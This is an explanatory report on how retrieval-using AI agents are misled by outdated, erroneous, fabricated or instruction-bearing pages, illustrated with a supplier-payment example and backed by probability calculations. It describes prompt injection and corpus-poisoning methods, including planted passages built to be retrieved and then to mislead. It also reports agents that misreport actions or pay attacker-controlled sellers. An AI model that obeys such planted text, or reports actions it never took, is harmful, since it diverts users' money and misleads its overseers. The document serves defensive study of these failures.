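# How unreliable inputs mislead AI agents that act on retrieved information

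## How an agent gets from a retrieved page to an action

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by choosing and carrying out steps with tools, such as searching, reading, running code or making payments. Agents look up much of the information they need during the task, such as a price, a dosage, a software package or a bank account number. A search agent searches the web and reads the results before it answers or acts. The pages it reads were not written for its task. Some are years old, some contain mistakes, and some were written to get the reader's money. So an agent can reason soundly from what it has read and still reach a wrong answer, state it confidently and act on it.

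Accountants face this problem with invoices. In 2024 an Australian construction firm paid AU$900,000 to criminals, according to *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), a guide from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales. The invoice came from the supplier's genuine email address, but someone had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank recovered most of the money. The usual precaution, also given in ICAEW's *How to identify and deal with fake invoices*, is to compare the bank details with supplier information the firm already trusts and has on file.

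Now suppose a furniture maker tells an agent to pay Northgate Timber, an imaginary supplier, £4,200 for a delivery in March. The invoice has no bank details, but the agent can search the company's files and the web, and it can send bank transfers. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test suite for agents by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, includes a similar task in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill from a text file, while an attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

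### Retrieval and the agent loop

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents relevant to a request and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. Their retriever turns the question $x$ and each passage $z$ into vectors and scores the passage by how well the two vectors match. A generator then writes the answer $y$ from the question and the passage, simply joined end to end. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer is a sum over the $k$ best-matching passages:

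$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is how well the passage matches the question. The second is the probability that the generator writes this answer when given that passage. No term represents whether the passage is true. A false page about Northgate's bank details matches a question about them as well as a true page does, and may match better if its author chose the words to fit that question.

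Search agents retrieve pages from the open web through rankings that their developers do not control, whereas a typical RAG system uses a fixed collection that its developers can inspect and correct. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main difference between the two. In its sample of 8,933 top-ranked results for ordinary queries, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly poor sites, with no attack under way.

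The loop that most agents run goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had a model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. Their Wikipedia version had three actions: search for a page, look up a string within it, and finish with an answer. Everything goes into the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. At step $t$ the context is

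$$c_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$$

where the $o$'s are observations and the $a$'s are actions, and the model picks its next action on the basis of $c_t$. Thoughts join the context too. A wrong account number that arrives at step 2 is still there at step 9, along with any conclusion the model has drawn from it.

Searching helped the model avoid inventing facts. In a sample of wrong answers that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of a model that only reasoned and none of the failures of the model that could search. But searching also introduced a new kind of failure, with 23% of the searching model's failures coming from searches that returned nothing useful.

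### The supplier's account number, step by step

The agent begins by writing a query, such as "Northgate Timber bank details". This query leaves out the town, which matters because there may be more than one Northgate Timber.

A search service returns a ranked list of results. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe each result as four fields: the address, the title, a snippet (the service's short summary) and, where available, machine-extracted text from the page. About 30% of the ordinary results they saved had only snippet-level content, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading. The site owner can often influence the snippet through the page's metadata, so the snippet may not match the page.

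Some services add a date. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the search function of its Claude models, lists a "page age" field, which shows when the site was last updated. A recent date is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because Northgate could have redesigned its website last week without anybody checking the account number on it.

The agent then chooses what to read. OpenAI documents searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions for its reasoning models, and a model may stop after searching. The basic version of Anthropic's search tool puts every result straight into the context. In newer versions, the model can first write code to filter the results, which removes irrelevant text but doesn't ensure that the rest is correct.

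The model then reasons over what it has and either searches again or stops. Anthropic's documentation lists one to three searches as typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparisons. A bank account number is a single fact, so the agent may research it the least, even though getting it wrong would cost the furniture maker more than any other lookup error that week.

Finally, the agent calls the payment tool with a name, an account number and an amount. The tool receives no record of which page the account number came from unless someone designed the system to keep one. The agent's written answer may not identify the page either, since OpenAI notes that the model often consults more sources than it cites.

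### One stream of text

When the agent is ready to pay, its context holds the furniture maker's standing rules, the request, several web pages and the model's own notes. Labels mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, but the model receives the labels and the text as one sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that style can outweigh the label, so a model may represent web text that sounds like a user's request much as it would a real one. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

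Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text from a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by passing commands and data to the database separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models can't separate the two, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. He advises limiting what the system can do when the model makes a mistake.

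Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a formal version. The word "pay" starts out as the same vector whether the user typed it or a stranger put it on a web page. Take equal shares of trusted and untrusted text, and let the best possible classifier sort them using only the model's internal representations. Its error rate is

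$$P_e=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98 the classifier errs 1% of the time, and only at 1 does it never err. For single words the overlap is certain. Deeper in the network, where representations also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it, which seems the weakest point in the argument. The theorem rules out a guarantee and gives no attack rate. It also does not cover systems in which a separate program, outside the model, authorises the payment.

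### Five kinds of bad input

The furniture maker's agent could go wrong on any of these pages:

- An outdated page. Northgate changed banks in January, and an old PDF on its website still has the closed account.
- A page that is false by mistake. A trade directory copied the account number and swapped two digits.
- A page that is true but about a different question. The details belong to Northgate's Irish sister company, and anyone who owes that company money should use them.
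- A page that somebody fabricated to persuade. A fraudster has published a notice of "updated payment details" with Northgate's logo and a plausible story about a change of bank.
- A page that contains instructions. A line in the text tells any AI system that handles payments to use a particular account.

The risk from an accurate page about a different question is easy to underrate, because checking the page's accuracy will not reveal the mismatch. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) asked agents why the odds of a US interest-rate cut had jumped that day on Polymarket, a betting market. GPT-6 Astra worked out that the movement was in the odds of a rate rise and scored 72 out of 100. DeepSeek V4 Pro bought nearly twice as much data but did not check that it had the market for the right meeting, and it scored zero.

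Outdated, mistaken, mismatched and fabricated pages are all misleading documents, meaning retrieved texts that support a false conclusion without giving the agent any instruction. They distort the agent's evidence, so it is still trying to pay Northgate but has a wrong belief about how. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction in retrieved content written by someone other than the agent's user or operator. It changes the agent's task, so the agent does what the page's author asked instead of what the furniture maker asked.

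The difference matters for defence because a filter that looks for commands will let through the fraudster's notice, which contains none, and the resulting payment looks like exactly what the user requested. A model can also ignore a page's commands and still act on its false statements. Chen, Ren and colleagues hid either commands to the agent or fabricated statements of fact in otherwise identical web pages. Averaged over 13 models, the commands worked in 0.3% of cases and the statements in 2.4%. When several fabricated sources appeared to agree independently, they worked in 24.8%. The commands were fairly plain, however, and the 70% that Ye and colleagues recorded is a reason not to conclude that models have learned to ignore instructions in web pages.

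### When no person checks the result

A clerk who finds two account numbers for Northgate can telephone the company, but an agent with authority to pay may pick one without checking. The furniture maker could require the agent to ask for confirmation before each payment, but this helps only if the person confirming compares the account number with a source other than the agent's summary.

Many systems leave out human review, and for small payments the reason is cost. Srivastava and Paul, who work for the payments company Gordon AI, report in *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) that the median agent payment in their production data was $0.007. They calculated that one human review would cost about a dollar, or 143 times as much. For a £4,200 timber bill, a review at that price is well worth it. Automatic checks are a poor substitute so far. Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged 6% of simulated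 sessions with a substituted payee, against 6.5% of honest sessions.

Performance varies widely between models. Chen, Hsieh and Fu tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers, through a gateway that their own company operates. Three models each passed 79 of the 80 tasks with no payment or budget errors. Nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once. Agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases in which a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought.

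An error in one step can also carry over into later ones. If the agent saves the fraudster's account number in the furniture maker's supplier file, it will find the number there the next month, in a trusted internal record. The accountant's precaution of checking against the file will then make the fraudster's number look correct. The chance of such an error grows with the number of steps that depend on retrieved information.

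Whether anyone can undo the payment depends on the payment system. The Australian firm's bank recovered most of the firm's money. On the cryptocurrency systems in both payment benchmarks, a settled transfer is final, so an agent that later corrects its answer does not get the money back.

### Attack success rate and calibration

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does or endorses what the attacker wanted. Researchers differ on what counts as a success. Chen, Ren and colleagues count a final answer that recommends the attacker's product. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark built on existing open-source applications, requires evidence from the application's own records, since an agent can report an action that never happened.

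The rate also applies only when the agent encounters the bad page. Chen, Ren and colleagues assume that the attacker has already got a page into the search results. Dong and colleagues kept only test cases in which a planted page had misled a baseline agent and ordinary results had not. If a fraudulent Northgate page appears in one search in 1,000 and misleads the agent 20% of the times it appears, it misleads the agent in one search in 5,000. For long reports, a related measure is the false-conclusion adoption rate, which is the share of finished reports in which the agent endorses a planted false conclusion.

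Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. An agent that reports 95% confidence in each of 200 account numbers is well calibrated if about 190 of them are correct. A furniture maker could let its agent pay when confidence is high and have it ask a person otherwise, but this safeguard fails if a persuasive false page raises the agent's confidence. Chen, Ren and colleagues found some indirect evidence that this can happen. After successful attacks, the models they tested rated their own corrupted answers 0.312 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than an outside auditor that did not know about the attack. The evidence is indirect because the ratings measured credibility, not the probability of being right.

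The evidence comes in several kinds. Some results are calculated from assumed error rates, and their accuracy depends on those assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers plant a document and isolate its effect, though they choose the document themselves. Comparative tests compare databases with web search, and trials of safeguards measure how much a defence helps against the attacks in the trial. Measurements of the live web show how much bad material it contains. Incident reports can establish that a particular harm happened, but not how common it is.

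## Calculations of how source errors become wrong actions

The furniture maker's agent has found an account number for Northgate Timber and must decide whether to pay £4,200 into it. Simple probability helps with much of this decision: how far several agreeing pages should raise the agent's confidence, how likely the agent is to accept a bad page during a long search, and how sure it should be before it pays. The inputs to the worked cases below are all assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so the results show how the quantities depend on one another but don't estimate how often real agents go wrong.

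### Agreement between sources

Suppose the agent starts with a 20% chance that a certain account belongs to Northgate. Suppose too that any page on the subject states this 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, a ratio of four to one. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For $n$ independent pages that all state the claim,

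$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times 4^{\,n}$$

The starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Three independent pages raise them to 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, which is a probability of 16/17, or 94%. But if all three pages copied the number from one old PDF, the second and third would agree with the first whether the PDF was right or wrong, so the agent should multiply by four only once. That gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50%.

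Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates the probability that AI systems are conscious, cites this example in discussing the risk of counting correlated evidence twice. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines independence strictly: two sources are independent if, given whether the claim is true, one source's report has no bearing on what the other reports.

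*Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) gives an exact correction for sources that fail this test. The correction factor is the real probability that all the sources state the claim, divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. For three exact copies, this factor is 0.8/0.8³, about 1.6, when the claim is true, and 0.2/0.2³, or 25, when it is false. Multiplying 64 by the first factor and dividing by the second gives 4 again. Most of the correction comes from the false case, because honest sources tend to agree on the truth anyway, but three of them will rarely give the same wrong account number unless they share an origin.

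*Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a rougher approximation for groups of related AI models. It treats $n$ sources with pairwise correlation $\rho$ as equivalent to $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 pages are equivalent to about 3.3 independent pages.

A second source can add evidence even if it shares an origin with the first. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give an example in which two friends each say that a storm is coming, based on weather reports that are right 80% of the time. The first friend's statement raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's statement raises it to 82% if the friends saw different weather reports. If they saw the same one, the probability still rises to 76%, because the second friend helps to establish what the report said. Similarly, two trade directories that copied Northgate's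 PDF protect the agent against a copying error, but not against the PDF being out of date. In *Dependencies in evidential reports*, Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) argue that dependent sources can be more informative than independent ones.

An agent often can't see who copied whom, but shared mistakes are a useful clue. In *Data Fusion* (2015), the calculated probability of copying rises with the number of false values two sources share, if the total number of shared values stays the same. The same misspelt street name in two directories therefore suggests copying more strongly than the same correct postcode does. The calculation needs more information when a source has already combined other sources. If the storm warning comes from a third friend who talked to the first two, its weight depends on how that friend allowed for the overlap. Pilditch and colleagues show that their method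 can't work this out and needs it as an input. An agent that reads a web page summarising other pages has the same problem.

A second AI model may not be an independent source either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Agents that all read the same feed do no better by conferring. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that they accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed it.

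The biggest omission, I would argue, would be intent.

A ratio of four to one suits pages whose errors are honest mistakes. A fraudster can publish a false account number on as many pages as needed, so the ratio may be close to one for pages that anyone can create. In that case, no amount of agreement should move the agent's estimate from 20%. Chen, Ren and colleagues' fabricated sources worked far more often when several seemed to agree, and schemes that vote over retrieved passages are safe only while an attacker controls few of the passages.

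Language models don't follow Bayes' rule closely. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured which answers a model favoured before and after it saw outside evidence. On arithmetic problems, the models gave their earlier leanings only 0.20 to 0.65 times the weight the rule requires.

### Exposure over a long task

Let $q$ be the share of pages that mislead on the point at issue, and $a$ the probability that the agent adopts the false claim when it reads such a page. The chance of at least one adoption in $n$ pages is

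$$P=1-(1-qa)^n$$

If we assume that $q$ is 2% and $a$ is 50%, each page has a 1% risk of causing a wrong action. The chance of at least one wrong action over 50 pages is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, and it passes 50% at 69 pages.

This calculation applies a standard argument about long tasks to reading. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states that the usual version assumes every step has the same independent chance of going right and the model never corrects a mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

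The independence assumption fails when misleading pages cluster by subject. Suppose one task in 25 concerns a subject on which half the pages mislead, and the other 24 tasks meet no misleading pages. The average share of misleading pages is still 2%. The agent almost certainly adopts a false claim in the one affected task and adopts none in the others, so about 4% of tasks are misled, compared with 39% under independence. But in the affected task, the agent adopts claims from misleading pages about 12 times and may take their agreement for confirmation.

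Differences between tasks also complicate the evidence from success rates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of task length. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be between a sixth and a quarter of that length. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

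Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. The tasks were synthetic and had no web pages, but the results give reason to doubt that an adoption rate measured over five pages will hold over fifty. The rate also depends on the false claim, since Kawada and Kellis found that models more readily accept errors they were already likely to make.

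An adopted claim does no harm if the agent corrects it in time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) account for correction in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without correction, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% avoid it. For the furniture maker, irreversible failure is a settled transfer to the wrong account.

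Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed. The results do suggest that reading more pages helps little when an agent fails to use the contrary evidence it already has.

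### Confidence needed before acting

Let $p$ be the probability that the account number is right, $G$ the gain from a right payment and $L$ the loss from a wrong one. Holding the payment is worth zero. Paying is better than holding when $pG>(1-p)L$, which gives a threshold of

$$p^*=\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a right payment gains 10 and a wrong one loses 1,000, the agent should pay only when it is more than 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%, confident that the payment is right. If the agent is answering a question instead, a right answer gains 10 and a wrong one loses only 10, because somebody will check it before relying on it, so any confidence above 50% is enough. The 94% confidence that three independent pages produced is enough to answer the question but not to make the payment, which would lose 49 on average.

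Now suppose that somebody can telephone Northgate on a number already on file. The call costs 1, and it confirms a right account number 95% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. A confirmation multiplies the odds by 19, from 16 to 304, which is 99.7%, so the agent pays. Otherwise it holds. The expected result is

$$\tfrac{16}{17}(0.95)(10)-\tfrac{1}{17}(0.05)(1{,}000)=6$$

Without the call the agent would hold and gain nothing, so the call is worth 6 before its cost and 5 after it.

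A fourth web page of the same quality as the first three would be worth nothing on its own, because even if it agreed, confidence would reach only 98.5% and the agent would still hold. Two more independent pages would be worth 3.7 together, before costs, because agreement from both would raise the agent's confidence to 99.6%, enough for it to act. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a checking system on the principle that a check has value only if it can change the decision. Their system looks two checks ahead to avoid missing such pairs.

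Their example is a delivery address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably use it unchecked to send some printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The same holds for Northgate's account number at 94% confidence, with the telephone call available and a gain of 10:

| Assumed loss from a wrong payment | Confidence needed to pay | Independent pages needed, starting from 20% | Best choice at 94% |
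|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 | Pay |
| 100 | 90.9% | 3 | Call, and pay if confirmed |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 5 | Call, and pay if confirmed |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 6 | Hold without calling |

If the possible loss is 100, the agent is already confident enough to pay before calling, but a call that costs 1 is still worth making. If the possible loss is 10,000, the agent's confidence stays below the threshold even when the call confirms the number, so the call wastes money and the agent needs a better check.

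The calculation is slightly different for agents that pay by default. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) derives a rule that a review is worth its cost when the probability of error exceeds $c/(\rho\gamma)$, where $c$ is the cost of the review, $\rho$ the reliability of the correction and $\gamma$ the average gain from it. If a £1 review corrects 95% of errors and each correction saves the whole £4,200, the review is worth its cost when more than about one payment in 4,000 is wrong.

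Researchers have begun to build these calculations into agents. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the probability of failure by its consequence to choose between acting, checking, asking for approval and declining. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to decide when an agent should question its user. This method matched or beat hand-tuned confidence thresholds in four kinds of task. In a simulated test, Wang, Wang and colleagues' system cut the cost of checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information. It let the agent proceed in only 44% of cases, and the fixed policy in only 39%.

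The calculation assumes that the agent's confidence figure is accurate, and near the threshold small errors in that figure are expensive. An agent that reports 99.5% confidence but is right 98% of the time loses 10 per payment on average. The calculation also assumes that the agent will use what a check finds. If it doesn't, the check is worthless, however reliable it is. Kawada and Kellis found that, on logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to judge it went on to adopt that answer 93% to 100% of the time.

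The agent also needs to know the stakes, but the furniture maker's request doesn't include what a wrong payment would cost. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) removed one or both costs from half of their test decisions. When asked for a direct answer, six small models correctly identified which costs were given in only 11% to 43% of cases. Even when given both costs, the models contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of decisions. Training reduced both faults considerably, and earlier work found larger models fairly coherent.

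### Why stakes and autonomy raise the requirement

The threshold rises with the ratio of loss to gain, so no single level of accuracy makes an agent reliable enough for every task. Aviation already sets reliability targets according to the stakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

An agent that pays without human review needs to be surer that a payment is right, even if the bill is the same. If a clerk reviews each proposed payment and stops 90% of the wrong ones at no cost, the expected loss from proposing a wrong payment falls from 1,000 to 100, and the agent needs to be only 90.9% sure. Without the clerk, it needs to be 99.0% sure. Being able to recover payments also lowers the threshold. If the bank is expected to recover 80% of the loss, the threshold without a clerk is 95.2%, and switching to irreversible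 transfers raises it back to 99.0%.

An autonomous agent may also make many payments before anyone checks them. To keep the chance of any wrong payment at or below 5%, an agent must be right at least 95% of the time if it makes one payment, and at least 99.9% of the time on each if it makes 50 independent payments.

Testing whether an agent meets such a standard requires watching it act. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to say whether to allow, block or defer them. When it had to gather the evidence itself and then take one correct action, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases. The two scores come from different sets of cases, so the gap is only a rough measure. Still, a furniture maker who tests the agent by asking it to judge finished payment requests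 would probably overestimate it.

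## Experiments with false documents in stored collections

The exposure calculation assumed that an agent adopts half of the false claims it reads. Researchers have measured this rate by putting false documents into a fixed collection and asking a model questions about them. The collection can be a document store, a company's knowledge base or the agent's own memory. The furniture maker's supplier files are one such collection, and somebody may have saved Northgate's old PDF with the closed account there.

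### Training knowledge against a retrieved passage

A model learns many facts during training, and a retrieved passage may contradict them. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models of the time on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug dosages, news and Olympic records. The models answered each question first without a document, and then with one in which the researchers had changed the answer. When a model had answered correctly without the document and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

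The models accepted small errors in documents more often than large ones. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the reference text gave 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg and 45 mg from a document, but not 3 mg or 300 mg. Checking whether a value is plausible in this way won't catch two swapped digits in an account number. The models also followed the document less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate by only 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

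Newer models still follow false documents much of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a single false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. But many of the questions were obscure. Without the false sentence, Claude answered only 52% correctly and GPT-5.5 62%, so the false sentence often did not replace a correct answer.

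Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, used only questions that all five of their models could reliably answer unaided. When the models then read a false document in the style of an encyclopedia article, they chose the document's answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge most often. Only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer the user would read. In a second experiment with more realistic writing tasks, the share of responses that flagged the false claim fell from nearly all to about a quarter as the claim became more plausible.

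The instructions make a large difference. When Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but the open-weight DeepSeek V3 still followed it 71% of the time. Such an instruction is little use when a model doesn't already know the fact, which is also when it depends most on retrieval. For example, no model is likely to have learned the account number of a small supplier like Northgate in training. Similarly, GPT-4o answered 9% of Wu and colleagues' news questions correctly without an article and 97% with the right one.

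### The two conditions for a planted passage

A false passage affects an answer only if the retriever returns it and the model then relies on it. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024, formally published in 2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues built planted passages with one part for each condition. Each passage began with the question itself, to get the passage retrieved, because no text resembles a question more closely. A short false account followed, written by GPT-4 to mislead the model. This version of the attack requires no access to the retriever or to the model that answers.

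The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five passages per question in collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded 97%, 99% and 91% of the time. The researchers also tested the two parts of the passages separately on the first dataset, Natural Questions, and confirmed that both conditions matter. Passages that contained only the question always reached the model but succeeded 3% of the time. The false accounts without the question succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever often missed them.

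These success rates were measured when nearly all the retrieved evidence was false. The system retrieved five passages per question, and on Natural Questions 96% of them were planted. The rates fell when the system retrieved more than five, because the extra passages were genuine. To reproduce these conditions in the furniture maker's files, a fraudster would have to crowd almost every real document about Northgate out of the retrieved results.

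*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) independently supports this reading. In its tests, the same attack succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions and 81% on each of the other two datasets. When the researchers added more texts containing the correct answers, success on Natural Questions fell to 11%. The retrieval score for the planted passages halved, from 0.96 to 0.48, but the success rate fell by more than four-fifths, so the passages apparently became less persuasive as well as harder to retrieve.

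Later attacks need fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one per question. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, one version of this attack succeeded 88% of the time, and 50% of the time after they added the correct texts. An attack's success also depends on the model answering the question. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared five single-passage attacks on eight models, and no attack was the strongest on all of them. None of the five defences they tried stopped every attack in every setting.

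Critics have raised objections to how researchers run and score these tests:

- Short documents. According to *Confundo* (2026), earlier tests often used texts so short that the system never had to split them into chunks, as it would with ordinary documents, and the attacks work poorly when it does. The paper goes on to present an attack that survives this step, so the objection weakens the older figures more than the case for concern.
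- Mentions counted as successes. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Their own check by hand gave similar rates. But Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best, and that defences can themselves introduce the attacker's answer.
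- Refusals counted as failed attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that a defence can bring the success rate close to zero by refusing most questions. None of the papers it reviews reports the share of refusals. By this measure, an agent that never paid any supplier would have a perfect record against fraud.

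### Outdated and misleading documents without an attacker

Most old documents were accurate when written. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared successive monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and generated 96,124 questions with both a current and an outdated answer. They told the models the current date and when each passage was last modified, and asked for the most current information, so in principle the models had enough information to choose correctly.

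A single outdated passage still more than tripled Llama 3.1 70B's rate of wrong answers. When the model received a current passage and two others that were on a similar subject but didn't answer the question, it was right 93.0% of the time, wrong 4.3% of the time, and declined to answer in the remaining cases. When an outdated passage replaced one of the uninformative ones, the model was right 81.1% of the time and wrong 14.1% of the time.

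The order of the passages also affected scores, but not in the same way for every model. Ouyang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, then expressed the average as a percentage. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B scored 84 when the current passage came first and 61 when the outdated one did. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the outdated passage first, scoring 62 compared with 8 when the current passage came first.

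Making the search engine favour recent documents only partly helped. The share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with the current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. The outdated documents were earlier versions of the same articles, so they resembled the current ones more closely than old web pages usually would. All three models in the test date from 2024, and newer models may use the dates better.

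Misleading documents can also come from ordinary discussion. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built the RAGuard dataset from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The searchable collection held 16,331 documents from Reddit. All eight models judged the claims less accurately with retrieved documents than without, even though the prompts warned that the documents might be wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.1% with one document and to 68.6% with five. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped by less than a percentage point, which is too small a change to mean much.

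When the models saw only documents that the researchers had labelled misleading, accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%, worse than guessing. This result is partly circular, because the researchers labelled a document misleading if it caused GPT-4 to misjudge the claim. The comparison between retrieval and no retrieval is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the labels. However, its only source was Reddit, and few people would rely on Reddit alone to check a politician's statistics. Zeng and colleagues also tested four people on 64 cases. The documents helped the two non-experts and barely changed the two experts' accuracy, but the sample is very small.

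### When retrieval makes answers worse

Whether retrieval helps depends on how much the model already knows and how good the collection is. Let $b$ be the model's accuracy without retrieval, $c$ its accuracy with a correct passage and $w$ its accuracy with a false one. If a share $g$ of retrieved passages is correct, accuracy with retrieval is $gc+(1-g)w$. This is higher than $b$ when

$$g>\frac{b-w}{c-w}$$

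Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o allow a rough estimate of this break-even share. Wu and colleagues report $b$ and $c$ directly. To estimate $w$, the calculation below assumes that when shown a false passage, the model keeps a right answer 33% of the time on every subject, which is its average in the test, and never corrects a wrong one because of the passage.

| Subject | Right without a passage | Right with a correct passage | Share of passages that must be correct |
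|---|---|---|---|
| News | 9% | 97% | 6% |
| All subjects | 47% | 94% | 40% |
| Dates | 54% | 99% | 45% |
| Drug dosages | 58% | 86% | 58% |
| Olympic records | 63% | 92% | 59% |

Even a collection that is mostly wrong improves a model's answers about recent news, because the model can answer almost none of those questions correctly without it. A collection improves answers about drug dosages only if more than half its passages are right. A model that has learned more in training needs a more accurate collection to benefit, unless false passages also mislead it less often.

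This calculation treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, but Ouyang and colleagues' scoring distinguishes the two. Their models often declined to answer when they retrieved neither the current nor the outdated passage, but tended to give a confident wrong answer when they retrieved only the outdated one. So the old PDF in the furniture maker's files could be worse than an empty folder. The agent might ask somebody for the number if it found nothing, but may not ask once it has an answer from the PDF.

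### Memory as a stored collection

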